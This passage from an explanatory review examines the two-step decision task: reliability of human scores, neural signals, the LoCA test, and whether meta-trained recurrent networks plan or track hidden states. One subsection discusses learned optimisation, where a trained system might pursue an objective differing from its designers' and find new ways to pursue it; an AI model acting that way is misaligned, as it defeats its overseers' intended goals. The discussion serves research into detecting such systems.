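The interaction score is noisy because it combines four stay probabilities, two of which come from rare transitions. Suppose someone plays 201 trials, wins half of them, and has the average stay probabilities from the online experiment described earlier (78%, 70%, 62% and 67%). Her true interaction score would be (78 − 70) − (62 − 67), or 13 percentage points. But the standard error of her measured score would be about 14 points, so chance could easily double her score or reduce it to zero.

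More trials would make the score more reliable. Shahar and colleagues estimate that the interaction would need about 350 trials to reach a within-session reliability of 0.8, but 25 of the 31 earlier studies they found used 201 or fewer. Hierarchical fitting also helps, but Shahar and colleagues warn that it may make the score more stable but less valid, since part of each person's estimate then comes from other people's data.

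Some of the instability between sessions may reflect real change, since many participants were teenagers whose way of choosing could have changed over 18 months. When the researchers calculated the interaction for each person separately, the correlation between sessions was 0.41 for people with a shorter gap and 0.13 for those with a longer one. Even 0.41 is low for a score meant to measure a lasting trait.

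### What response times add

The response-time score in the table is the average time a person takes to make the second-stage choice after a rare transition, minus the average time after a common one. Shahar and colleagues suggest why planning should increase this score. A planner heads for the state with the best option, and in their simulations that state also tended to have a larger difference in value between its two options (0.59, compared with 0.27 in the other state), which makes the choice easier and faster. A planner usually reaches that state by a common transition, so it should choose faster after common transitions than after rare ones.

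To use this information, the researchers combined the hybrid model with a drift-diffusion model, which describes a decision as evidence building up unevenly until it reaches one of two boundaries. The average speed of the build-up towards the chosen option a and away from the other option a′ is:

drift rate = b · [Q(a) − Q(a′)]

The constant b converts differences in value into speed, so larger differences produce faster and more consistent choices. Other parameters set the distance between the boundaries and the time spent seeing the options and pressing the key.

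In simulations of 200 trials, adding response times to the choice data raised the correlation between the true and estimated w from 0.61 to 0.90. With choices alone, 1,000 trials gave a correlation of only 0.82. But the researchers simulated the learners with the same model they then fitted. In the real participants, w was no more stable over time with response times (0.20 when fitted individually and 0.14 when fitted hierarchically) than without them.

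The researchers got a more reliable measure by using a statistical model to estimate a hidden factor behind both the interaction and the response-time difference. This factor had a correlation of 0.75 between sessions, which suggests that it captures stable differences between people. It is less certain that these are differences in planning, because people can respond faster after common transitions without using the transitions to plan, as they did in the Lisbon experiment.

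### Mental load, compulsivity and damage to the brain

Despite this noise, the score changes in some of the ways that a measure of planning should. Ross Otto and colleagues reported in 2013 that people rely more on model-free choice when they have to do another mentally demanding task at the same time. According to Kool and colleagues' summary of the literature, stress has a similar effect, and working memory, processing speed and age also predict people's scores.

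These findings suggest that model-based choice uses limited mental resources. Kool and colleagues add that it is sensible to give up model-based choice under pressure when it brings no extra reward. An experiment with the original task therefore can't distinguish people who are too busy to plan from people who can still plan but decide that it isn't worth the effort. The lack of extra reward may also explain why researchers have found many ways to reduce planning in the original task but few to increase it.

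The best-known use of the score is in psychiatry. Claire Gillan and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, linked weaker model-based choice to a dimension of compulsive symptoms that cuts across diagnoses. They tested people from the general population online, which makes large samples practical. With a score this noisy, large samples are essential, because measurement error weakens any correlation:

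observed correlation = true correlation · √(reliability of one measure · reliability of the other)

If the interaction score has a reliability of 0.52 and a symptom questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.30 between them will appear as about 0.21. Low reliability also makes differences between groups harder to detect. Shahar and colleagues simulated studies with 100 people in each group and 200 trials per person. When the groups' true values of w differed by half a standard deviation, only 11% of the studies found a significant difference. With 500 people in each group, 53% did.

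Random error makes a real link harder to find, so a systematic cause is a more plausible explanation for a link that appears repeatedly in large samples. In the Lisbon experiment, explaining the task was enough to get some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder to plan. Some low scores may therefore come from people not working out the task, or misunderstanding it, rather than from an inability to plan. Differences between versions of the task also make scores harder to compare. *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology* draws on five samples that played alternative versions, and their scores are comparable only if each version measures the same ability.

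The task can also miss a planning problem that another test detects. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* reports that people with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex planned poorly in a board game, Four-in-a-Row, and searched fewer moves ahead. In the two-step task, their first choices were no worse than those of the comparison groups. But neither they nor the comparison groups showed evidence of model-based planning, so the task had little chance of revealing a deficit.

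### Signals in the brain

Earlier studies had found that activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives dopamine, follows prediction errors, and researchers generally assumed these errors were model-free. Daw and colleagues scanned their 17 participants partly to test that assumption.

The two strategies produce different errors when the participant reaches the second stage. After the rewarded rare transition in the worked example, the model-free value of A is 0.75 and its model-based value is 0.575. If the participant picks A again and then chooses an option worth 0.5 in pink, the model-free error is −0.25, while the error measured against the model-based prediction is only −0.075. Daw and colleagues modelled the brain signal as a combination of the two:

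signal = b₁ · δ_MF + b₂ · (δ_MB − δ_MF)

Here δ_MF is the model-free error and δ_MB is the error measured against the model-based prediction. The signal is purely model-free if b₂ is 0 and purely model-based if b₂ equals b₁.

Both coefficients were reliably above zero in the ventral striatum, so the signal reflected both kinds of prediction. People with a higher w, estimated from their choices, also tended to have a larger model-based part in the signal, a relation that accounted for about 28% of the variation between people. A second analysis, of activity at the start of the trial, found a similar relation with w, although the average interaction between reward and transition in that activity was not significant. With only 17 people, the estimates are imprecise, but they provide some evidence that w is not just an artifact of the fitted model.

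The result also complicates the idea of two separate systems. A planner doesn't need this kind of prediction error, because it learns the transitions and immediate rewards and calculates everything else. Daw and colleagues suggest model-based predictions may help train model-free values, so that the brain stores the results of planning and can reuse them without planning again. fMRI can't show whether dopamine neurons carry the mixed signal, because it measures blood oxygen, which several kinds of activity affect.

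Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex and striatum*, recorded from 661 single neurons in two macaques. Their task kept the 70% and 30% transitions and the two options in each second-stage state, but it had three reward sizes, and each option's reward stayed the same for at least five to nine trials. In simulations, planners earned about 5% more than model-free learners.

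The clearest signs of model-based choice were in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Its neurons tracked both rewards and transitions more strongly than neurons in the other regions. Around the time of the next first-stage choice, their activity also reflected the combination of previous choice, transition and reward that a planner needs. In this region, 30% of neurons tracked model-based but not model-free values, and another 18% tracked both.

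The striatum again showed a mixture. Neurons in two of its parts, the caudate and the putamen, responded positively to the current reward and negatively to the previous one, as a prediction error should. Caudate neurons also changed how they represented the two first-stage options after a rare transition, which is hard to explain if the region stores only model-free values. The researchers had expected a stronger and more specific model-free signal in the striatum, and they suggest that the monkeys' long training may have weakened it.

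After long training, the monkeys may also have been inferring hidden conditions instead of planning, as Miranda, Butler and colleagues acknowledge. Recordings alone can't settle this, because a neuron whose activity follows model-based values may be responding to something closely related to them. Interfering with a brain region provides stronger evidence that it matters. In rats, temporarily shutting down either the hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, reduced model-based choice. Akam and colleagues found that inhibiting the anterior cingulate cortex in mice impaired the use of transitions but left simple reinforcement by reward intact. Their task included reversals that made the hidden-condition shortcut much less useful.

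## Why artificial agents are given the task, and which learner it tests

Researchers have run the two-step task on artificial neural networks since at least 2016, and on large language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, since at least 2022. They borrowed the experiment from psychology for practical reasons, each of which has limits.

### The case for a psychology experiment

Most tests of AI systems measure how well a system does. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) argues that such tests overlook how the system gets its results. It reports seven psychology experiments on 35 language models. In one, the player pumps up an imaginary balloon to earn more money and loses it all if the balloon bursts. Two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 performed equally well but were at opposite extremes of risk-taking, which their performance scores alone would not have shown.

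Planners and model-free learners are even harder to tell apart by performance in the original two-step task, where they earn almost the same reward. Their choices are more informative, although a strong reward-by-transition interaction can come from a shortcut as well as from planning.

The task is also useful because it needs no access to the agent's internals, so an outsider can test a commercial model even if its owner keeps its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) secret. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, tested OpenAI's language model through the company's public interface. They point out that psychologists have long studied the human mind, which is also hard to look inside. When the weights are available, researchers have less reason to study only behaviour. They can record the activity of every unit in the network, change some of it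 and replay the same trial, which nobody can do with a person.

An artificial agent can also play as many trials as the researcher likes without getting tired. The extra trials remove much of the random error that makes a person's score from 200 trials unreliable. They also make it easier to tell planning from latent-state inference, since that comparison may need far more trials than a person can complete.

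Memorised answers are a common problem in testing language models, because the test may be in the text they learned from. Binz and Schulz suspected this when they gave GPT-3 famous puzzles. In one puzzle, the solver sees four cards, marked A, K, 4 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to test a rule about vowels and even numbers. GPT-3 gave the accepted answer, A and 7. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in a different order, it chose A and K.

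A language model can't memorise the answers to the two-step task, because the computer generates the transitions and rewards at random. But its training data may include descriptions of the experiment. Articles on the task explain that a planner tends to switch after a rewarded rare transition, and Binz and Schulz's prompts used spaceships and aliens, as did some earlier studies of people. The model could follow a description of good play without working out where each ship leads. Binz and Schulz discuss this risk for the puzzles but not for the two-step task. A new story or different transition probabilities would make memorised material harder to apply.

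A small network that was never trained on text avoids this problem but has a related one, because it may be trained on the task for thousands of episodes before the test. The random events are new in each episode, so the network can't memorise the right choices, but it can still learn a fixed rule that works in every episode.

Researchers can also compare an agent's results with data from people. Coda-Forno and colleagues scale each score so that 0 represents an agent that chooses at random and 1 represents the average person. However, the human average depends heavily on the instructions, and models and people do the task under different conditions. In *CogBench*, a language model plays 20 rounds described in text, while Daw and colleagues' participants played 201 rounds for money. A language model that scores 1 has the same regression coefficient as the average person, but it may have reached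 it in a different way.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also favour these experiments because psychologists have validated them over many years. The two-step task is less well validated than this suggests, because people's scores changed a lot between sessions. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet shown that the scores mean anything for language models outside the experiments.

### Planning that nobody designed

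The task also bears on the AI safety question of whether training can produce a system that plans, even if nobody built a planner into it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches for weights that make a system score well on some measure. The resulting system might also search, by comparing possible actions or plans against an objective represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system a mesa-optimiser.

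The main concern is that a system's objective may differ from the one its designers used in training. In a new situation, a system that only repeats old responses is likely to fail, but a planner with the wrong objective could find effective new ways to pursue it.

A two-step result can provide some evidence about whether training has produced a planner. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a network with a model-free algorithm and found that it made choices researchers would normally interpret as model-based. They warned that other interpretations were possible.

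This evidence is limited because Hubinger and colleagues' definition concerns the process inside a system, and the task records only choices. The task is also so small that a network could learn a suitable response to each situation without ever searching. A negative result would be inconclusive too, because a system that can plan may gain little from planning in the original task.

The task provides almost no evidence about a system's objective. Suppose one network has learned to seek reward and another to seek a signal that always accompanied reward in training. If the signal still accompanies reward in the test, both will make the same choices. A researcher would have to separate the signal from the reward to tell the networks apart, which the standard task does not do.

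### Where the learning happens

"Model-free" can describe the algorithm that trained an agent or the strategy the agent uses during the test, and the two may differ. To tell which learner the task is testing, a researcher has to know what changes inside the agent from one trial to the next.

Many agents, such as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, adjust their weights as they gain experience. MuZero's weights hold a learned model of the game, which it searches before each move. A new reward changes MuZero's later behaviour only through the training algorithm, which updates the weights, so an experiment on MuZero tests that algorithm.

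A recurrent network can learn while its weights stay fixed, because its activity at each step feeds into the next and can carry information about earlier trials. Wang and colleagues trained such a network to choose between two options, each with an unknown chance of reward. These chances stayed the same for each 100-trial episode and then changed. After 20,000 episodes, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new episodes. It lost less reward through poor choices than two standard algorithms for this kind of problem. A version that received no information about its rewards performed at chance.

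With its weights frozen, the network could use those rewards only through its activity. This is an example of meta-reinforcement learning, in which a slow algorithm adjusts the weights over many tasks until the network can learn each new one faster through its activity.

The faster procedure need not resemble the slow algorithm. In another experiment, the chances of reward changed during each episode, quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. Wang and colleagues fitted a simple prediction-error learner to the network's choices and found a higher learning rate in the fast-changing episodes. Because the weights were frozen, this rate described learning in the network's activity, not the algorithm that had trained it. Likewise, a two-step test of such a network measures the strategy in its activity, which may not be model-free even though the training was.

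A language model can learn from its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. This is called in-context learning. Before each choice in the two-step task, Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 a list of its earlier trips, with the spaceship it had taken, the planet it had reached, the alien it had traded with and whether it had received treasure or junk. GPT-3's weights stayed the same throughout, so deleting the list would have removed everything it had learned from the session.

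In-context learning also depends on activity inside the network, but the full record of past trials remains in the text, and the language model can use any line of it when making a choice. A recurrent network has only what its activity has preserved. GPT-3 was also trained differently, to predict text rather than to collect treasure, so its training algorithm was neither model-free nor model-based reinforcement learning.

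An agent can learn in more than one of these ways at once. If Wang and colleagues had let the weights change during the test, the network's choices could have reflected both the training algorithm and the learning procedure carried out by the network's activity. Researchers therefore need to report whether they froze the weights.

### The LoCA test

Algorithms that learn by changing the weights of large networks usually need many steps of experience before their behaviour changes much, so the effect of one reward on the next choice is a poor test of whether they plan. Inspired by work such as Daw and colleagues' experiment, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) designed a different test for these algorithms in *The LoCA Regret* (LoCA is short for Local Change Adaptation). Like reward devaluation in rats, the test changes the value of one outcome and then checks whether behaviour changes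 elsewhere.

The agent moves around an environment with two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. Only the goals give rewards. The original test has three phases:

- **Phase 1.** T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2. The agent trains from starting points throughout the environment and learns to head for T1 from most of them.
- **Phase 2.** T1 now gives only 1. The agent starts every episode in a small zone around T1 that it can't leave, so it can learn about the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
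- **Phase 3.** The rewards stay as they were in phase 2, but the agent trains from starting points throughout the environment again.

After the change, T2 is the better goal from almost everywhere outside the zone. An ideal planner heads for T2 as soon as phase 3 begins, because it knows the way and has learned that T1 is worth less. A model-free learner has updated its values only near T1, so it needs more experience before it switches to T2 from other places.

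To measure the delay, the researchers pause training at regular intervals and start the agent about midway between the goals. They then calculate the LoCA regret:

regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) · Δ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of test episodes at check i in which the agent reaches T2 within a time limit, and Δ is the number of training steps between checks. An ideal planner has a regret of 0.

Van Seijen and colleagues first tried this on a grid of 100 squares. They compared Sarsa(λ), a model-free algorithm, with a planner that they had slowed down by adding irrelevant information to its input. When both learned the second set of rewards from scratch, their regrets were too similar to show which one was planning, at about 30,000 steps for Sarsa(λ) and 33,000 for the planner. After the first two phases of the LoCA test, the regrets were about 15,000 for Sarsa(λ) and 0 for the planner.

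They then tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. MuZero's regret was between about 2,200 and 6,100 steps, depending on its settings, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). MuZero adapted faster than this model-free algorithm but fell well short of an ideal planner, even though the problem was simple and MuZero had achieved the best results on Atari games. They also tried PlaNet, which also learns a model and searches it, but it couldn't learn the task well enough to receive a score.

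Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, point out that the size of the regret is hard to interpret. In phase 3 the agent sees the whole environment again, so even an algorithm without a model can adapt. They replaced the regret with a pass-or-fail result. An agent passes if, during phase 2, while it is still training only near T1, it performs almost as well as possible from starting points throughout the environment. An agent that did not perform well in phase 1 receives no result.

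Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on this version. DreamerV2 learns a model and uses imagined experience from it to improve its choices. Both algorithms had to use images to move a simulated two-part arm to one of two targets, and both failed.

The main cause was how the algorithms trained their models. Each algorithm stores its past experience in a replay buffer and trains its model on samples from it. When Wan and colleagues left the old experience in the buffer, DreamerV2's model kept predicting too much reward at T1. When they cleared the buffer at the change, the model learned the new reward at T1, but its predictions for the rest of the environment became wrong. Neural networks often lose knowledge when they stop training on it, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

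An agent can also fail because of how it plans. Wan and colleagues compared three simple model-based methods on a grid, where forgetting was not a problem. All three learned the first task about equally well, but only one passed:

| What the method did | Result in phase 2 |
|---|---|
| Predicted one step ahead and updated the values of randomly chosen locations | Passed |
| Predicted one step ahead and updated only the value of its current location | Failed |
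| Predicted two steps ahead and updated the values of randomly chosen locations | Failed |

The method that updated only its current location never revised its values outside the zone around T1. The two-step predictions failed because they were correct only if the agent kept behaving as it had in phase 1. Stored predictions in a successor representation can go wrong for the same reason when the best route changes. With both failing methods, the agent mostly moved back and forth without reaching either goal, so it earned even less than Sarsa(λ), which kept going to T1 and collecting the smaller reward.

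An agent that fails the LoCA test may still have a model. The model may be inaccurate, or the agent may not use it well enough to change its behaviour in places it hasn't recently visited. Passing is stronger evidence of planning than a reward-by-transition interaction, because the reward changes only once and the agent has had no chance to learn a rule such as "when T1 gives 1, go to T2". Passing would be much weaker evidence for a network that had practised thousands of such changes, because it could have learned that rule.

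The test also requires that the researcher be able to stop all learning during evaluation by freezing the weights, as Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) explain in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. This makes the test a poor fit for a recurrent network that learns through its activity, because such a network continues to learn after its weights are frozen.

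Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues also showed that a different replay buffer could at least partly fix the failures of PlaNet and DreamerV2. In this buffer, new experience replaces only the oldest experience from similar states, so the agent can discard outdated rewards near T1 without losing its experience of T2. Both algorithms adapted substantially better with it.

Another solution is to give an agent separate models for different parts of the environment, so that it can correct one without disturbing the others. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report that this greatly improved PlaNet and Dreamer. They also introduced harder versions of the test, with random variation in the rewards and, in one version, a zone around T1 that becomes slippery in phase 2. Their method divides the environment by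 its rewards. This suits the LoCA test, where the rewards mark out the important areas, but it may work less well elsewhere.

No LoCA results appear to have been published in 2025 or 2026, so it isn't clear how newer algorithms would perform. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) addresses the related problem of outdated experience with an agent based on DreamerV3. When its prediction errors rise abruptly, the agent discards old experience and retrains its model. This method is for changes in how the environment behaves, whereas LoCA changes a reward. Discarding experience from the whole buffer could also cause the forgetting that Wan and colleagues saw, because an agent confined near T1 can't replace the experience it had from elsewhere.

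*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues from the earlier LoCA results that an agent can learn a model and search it, yet be unable to revise only the outdated parts. It also points out that LoCA is a narrow test of this ability, because it involves only a local change in reward and the agent starts afresh in each episode.

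## Recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning

In 2016, Wang and colleagues used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network on the two-step task, but the network's choices resembled a planner's. Researchers have since disagreed about what the network was doing, and one group has examined the internal workings of similar networks to find out.

### The network and its training

The network was a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, with 48 units. Each unit holds a number, c, that carries over from one time step to the next, and updates it at every step:

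new c = f · old c + i · g

Here g is a new value, and the gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1. The unit calculates all three from the current input and the activity of all the units. It keeps its stored value when f is near 1 and i is near 0, and replaces that value with g when f is near 0 and i is near 1. The network can therefore store a fact for many steps and discard it later.

Each trial takes two time steps. At every step the network receives the current state, its previous action, the reward that followed that action, and the number of the step. With the labels from the earlier sections, a rewarded rare transition looks like this:

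| Time step | Current state | Previous action | Previous reward | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First stage | None | None | The network picks A |
| 2 | Blue | A | 0 | The network responds and wins |
| 3 | First stage | Its response in blue | 1 | The network picks A or B for the next trial |

At step 3 the input shows that a reward has just arrived, but no longer shows that the network was in blue or had picked A. Those facts can affect the next choice only if the network's activity has preserved them.

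The network produces a probability for each action and a single number, V, which is its estimate of the reward still to come. Wang and colleagues trained it with an algorithm called advantage actor-critic. The "actor" is the set of action probabilities and the "critic" is V. For each step, the algorithm compares V with the reward that followed:

R = r₀ + γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + … + γᵏ · V(k steps later)

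δ = R − V

The rewards r₀, r₁ and so on come from the current step and the steps after it. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the last term represents the rewards beyond the first k steps. If δ is positive, the action turned out better than the network predicted, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make that action more likely in the same situation. If δ is negative, the algorithm makes the action less likely. The algorithm also moves V towards R and adds a small bonus for varied choices so that the network doesn't settle on one action too early.

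None of these quantities records where an action leads, so the algorithm is model-free. But it also traces each error back through earlier time steps and changes the weights that determined what the network kept in its activity. In this experiment it went back up to 20 steps, the length of an episode. If remembering the last second-stage state would have improved later choices, training gradually makes the network remember it. A model-free algorithm can therefore produce a network that uses transitions.

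### The task and the result

Each episode lasted ten trials. At the start of each one, Wang and colleagues cleared the network's activity and randomly picked one of the second-state options to be the better state. Throughout the episode, that state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. In every episode, option A led to pink on 75% of trials and option B led to blue on 75%. Wang and colleagues chose this design to make planning more useful, citing Kool and colleagues. The better first choice brought a reward on 70% of trials (0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1) and the other on 30%.

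Because the transitions never changed, training could build them into the weights. In each new episode, the network only had to find out whether pink or blue was better.

Wang and colleagues then froze the weights, let the network play new episodes and calculated its stay probabilities. They described the resulting profile as perfectly model-based. The network performed at chance when they withheld the reward from its input.

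However, Wang and colleagues suspected that their network was a model-free system with a suitable representation of the task. Akam, Costa and Dayan had shown that such a system can produce the same pattern.

### How a tally can pass for a plan

A short calculation shows how little the network needed to behave as it did. As in the reduced task, there are only two hidden conditions, one in which pink is the better state and one in which blue is. A win in pink has a probability of 0.9 if pink is better and 0.1 if blue is, so it multiplies the odds that pink is better by nine. A loss in blue does the same, while a win in blue or a loss in pink divides those odds by nine.

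A learner can therefore keep a tally, n, which starts each episode at 0. It adds 1 after a win in pink or a loss in blue, and subtracts 1 after a loss in pink or a win in blue. The probability that pink is better is then:

q = 9ⁿ / (9ⁿ + 1)

The learner picks A when n is above 0, picks B when n is below 0, and guesses when n is 0. This is latent-state inference for a task whose condition never changes within an episode.

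Suppose the learner picks A on the first trial, makes a rare transition to blue and wins. The tally falls to −1, so the learner switches to B. If it had made a common transition to pink and won, the tally would have risen to 1 and the learner would have stayed with A. Its choices show the reward-by-transition interaction, even though the tally depends only on which state it reached and whether it won, not on its first-stage choice.

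Now compare a planner that has the same evidence. It first works out the chance of a reward in each state:

V(pink) = 0.9 · q + 0.1 · (1 − q)

V(blue) = 0.1 · q + 0.9 · (1 − q)

It then looks ahead from each first-stage option, using the 75% and 25% transitions:

Q(A) − Q(B) = 0.5 · [V(pink) − V(blue)] = 0.4 · (2q − 1)

The result is positive whenever q is above 0.5, which happens when n is above 0. After the win in blue, for example, q is 0.1, Q(A) is 0.34 and Q(B) is 0.66. The planner and the tally-keeper prefer the same option on every trial, so if each always picks its preferred option, they cannot be distinguished by their choices.

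There is also a reason to expect training to produce something like the tally. The algorithm raises the average reward over thousands of episodes, and the highest possible average comes from weighing the evidence by Bayes' rule and acting on the result. *Meta-learned models of cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) builds a research programme on the finding that meta-learning can construct Bayes-optimal learning algorithms. In this small task, the Bayes-optimal algorithm needs a single running number and no search. Similarly, Wang and colleagues expected networks trained on varied but structured tasks to end up in a "grey area" between model-free and model-based learning.

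### Prediction errors and a second set of networks

In 2018 the DeepMind group published a larger set of simulations to support the theory that the dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex much as actor-critic training adjusts an LSTM, and that the trained cortex then learns through its own activity. For the two-step task, the group trained eight networks from different random starting points. Common transitions now had a probability of 80%, and the better state could change during an episode. The networks again showed the model-based pattern with their weights frozen.

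This time the group also examined how each of the last five trials affected the next choice. Both the latest trial and older ones influenced it, as they did in 21 rats on a similar task. The influence of older trials is evidence against the cue-following shortcut but not against latent-state inference.

The group then analysed the prediction errors (δ in the training algorithm) of one of the eight networks over 30 episodes of 100 trials. These errors have no effect during the test, because the weights are frozen, but they can still be calculated from V. A model-based learner's errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's errors, and a model-free learner's errors accounted for practically none. In Daw and colleagues' model, both kinds of learner have the same error when the reward arrives, so the model-free result presumably measures only what those errors explain beyond the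 model-based errors.

This could explain why Daw and colleagues found that a supposedly model-free signal in the human striatum reflected model-based predictions. A simple error signal can reflect the structure of a task if its predictions come from a network that has learned that structure. The match is only partial, because the human signal combined model-based and model-free predictions, while the network's was almost purely model-based.

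However, the errors don't show how the network arrived at its predictions. Training pushes V towards the reward that follows, regardless of how the network computes it. A network with an accurate tally can produce accurate values without looking ahead, and its errors will then resemble a planner's.

Another simulation in the same work suggests latent-state inference. The group trained a network on a task from monkey research in which a target appears on the left or the right. Only one side is rewarded at a time, and the sides occasionally swap. After the network experienced a change on one side, its value for the other side also changed before it had tried that side again. Its activity at the start of each trial fell into one of two clusters, depending on which side was rewarded, and switched clusters after a swap. This task has no branching sequence of states to plan through, so the result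 doesn't establish what the two-step networks did, but it does show that a network of this design will track a hidden condition when doing so is enough to earn rewards.

### Looking inside the networks

A trained network outputs the exact probability of each action on every trial, whereas researchers have to estimate a person's probabilities from a limited number of choices. With the exact probabilities, they can detect small differences between a planner and a latent-state learner that would be almost impossible to detect in people.

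The planner and the latent-state learner can make different choices if the planner learns about each state separately, as Daw and colleagues' does. If both states start at a value of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5, a win in pink followed by a loss in pink raises the planner's value for pink to 0.75 and then lowers it to 0.375. Blue is still at 0.5, so the planner now favours B. The latent-state learner's tally rises to 1 and returns to 0, which leaves it with no preference. Unlike the planner, the latent-state learner also treats every outcome in pink as evidence about blue.

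In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Li and Mattar (2022) trained recurrent networks on the task and fitted four families of learner to the networks' action probabilities: model-free, cue-following (which they call reward-as-cue), model-based and latent-state. The model-based and latent-state families fitted best overall, but only the latent-state learner's predictions matched the networks' action probabilities trial by trial. The more training a network received, the closer it came to the latent-state solution.

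Li and Mattar also examined the networks' activity. When the activity on each trial is treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, the points fall into groups according to the last second-stage state and whether it brought a reward. Within each group the points form a curve, and a point's position along the curve roughly matches the network's probability of choosing each action. This is close to what we would expect if the networks held a belief that shifted a little with each outcome. If they tracked only that belief, one curve would be enough, because a reward in the pink state and no reward in the blue state would change it in the same way. The networks kept more detail than that, which may be why Li and Mattar call the representation an "augmented" latent state.

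This is the most direct evidence on the dispute, and it supports what Wang and colleagues had suspected in 2016. But it comes from a conference poster whose abstract doesn't give the size of the differences. The result also doesn't rule out a network that combines the two strategies, inferring the hidden condition and then calculating forward from it like the planner that used q in the example above, because such a network would weigh evidence exactly as a latent-state learner does.

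To rule that out, a researcher would have to change the transitions. Suppose the network trains with fixed transitions, and the researcher then freezes its weights and reverses the transitions so that A leads mostly to blue. A network with a fixed rule would keep picking A when it estimated that pink was better. In the 2016 version, it would then win on 30% of trials, fewer than the 50% it would win by guessing. But a planner would make the same mistake if its transition model were stored in the frozen weights. The failure would therefore show that the network cannot adjust to new transitions, but not whether it plans using the ones it learned.

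A better experiment would vary the transitions during training and then test the network on new ones. Stored rules would be little help there, so success would be good evidence of planning. The 2016 experiment could not provide this evidence because it used the same transitions in training and testing. Wang and colleagues suggested that more varied training might lead to real planning. They cited a 2007 experiment by Roman Ilin and colleagues, in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes learned to approximate dynamic programming, a standard way of calculating values from a model.

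Researchers could also test for planning by intervening on a network's activity. If the network plans, its activity should contain a forecast of the state that each option will lead to, and altering only that forecast should change its choice. A network that only keeps a tally has no forecast to alter. Li and Mattar's abstract describes the networks' activity and the fitted learners, but no such intervention.

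### The debate on LessWrong

People who worry about learned optimisation also discussed what these networks had learned. *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* (Scholl, 2020) summarised the 2018 work and an interview with Botvinick, then DeepMind's director of neuroscience research. The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum with many readers interested in AI safety.

According to Scholl, Botvinick's group built a system that learns to learn without intending to. They noticed that a recurrent network trained on a series of related tasks had developed its own learning algorithm. Scholl listed three conditions that seemed sufficient for this: the system has a memory, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains its weights, and the training tasks resemble one another. It seemed to Scholl that Botvinick regarded these learned algorithms as something that training tends to produce.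 One reader took this as evidence that learned optimisers would be likely and hard to avoid.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, argued in the comments on Scholl's post that the result followed from basic theory. When an agent can't see everything that matters, the best policy has to depend on what it has observed so far. In a choice between two options with unknown chances of reward, a good policy must try both and then favour the one that gives rewards more often. Any training that works will produce such a policy, and it will look like learning. Shah accepted that the learning took place in the network's activity, and that it was reasonable to call it a separate learning algorithm. But he objected that readers were changing their minds because of a result they should have expected.

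Scholl replied that the researchers themselves had been surprised, although nearly all of them had published on machine learning before. He added that a group at OpenAI had described a similar network in similar terms. He also cited the result of the two-step experiment, which was meant to distinguish a model-free system from one that looks ahead. The evidence seemed to favour looking ahead, which sounded to Scholl like search, the defining feature of a learned optimiser.

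That last argument is the weakest part of his case, because the 2016 paper offers the simpler explanation. Another commenter argued more generally that a policy could solve the choice tasks with a simple heuristic, such as usually picking whatever had given the most reward in the last few steps, and would then have none of the properties of an optimiser. Someone else replied that the networks do more than repeat rewarded choices, because their activity tracks the quantities needed for Bayes-optimal choice. Both could be right about the two-step task, because the tally is Bayes-optimal and involves no search.

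Shah's argument has held up well. It implies that a network will carry forward whatever information improves its choices, and Li and Mattar later found that networks carry forward close to the minimum the task requires. Another reader, who had upvoted Scholl's post, agreed with Shah that it was not evidence about models' internal structure, and so not really evidence about learned optimisation. But Scholl was right that the learning procedure in a network's activity can differ from the one that trained its weights.

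### Adding a memory for single events

A running belief is less useful when the best choice depends on one particular past event. In 2018, members of the DeepMind group gave a network an episodic memory for such cases. The memory stores copies of the network's activity, each with a cue that was present at the time. When a cue appears again, the network retrieves the matching copy, and a gate controls how much of it to restore.

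In one version of the two-step task, some trials began with a cue from an earlier trial. The cue meant that the second-stage state reached on that earlier trial would give the same reward again. To choose well, the network had to recall that state and its reward, then pick the option that commonly led there. On the other trials, it had to rely on recent experience as usual. A network trained with a model-free algorithm learned to do both, and its choices resembled those of people on a similar task.

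This test is harder than the ten-trial version because no single tally can hold every past outcome. But as in that version, the network may not be planning once it has retrieved a memory. A fixed rule such as "after recalling a win in pink, pick A" gives the same choice as planning if A always leads mostly to pink.

### Two networks in one agent

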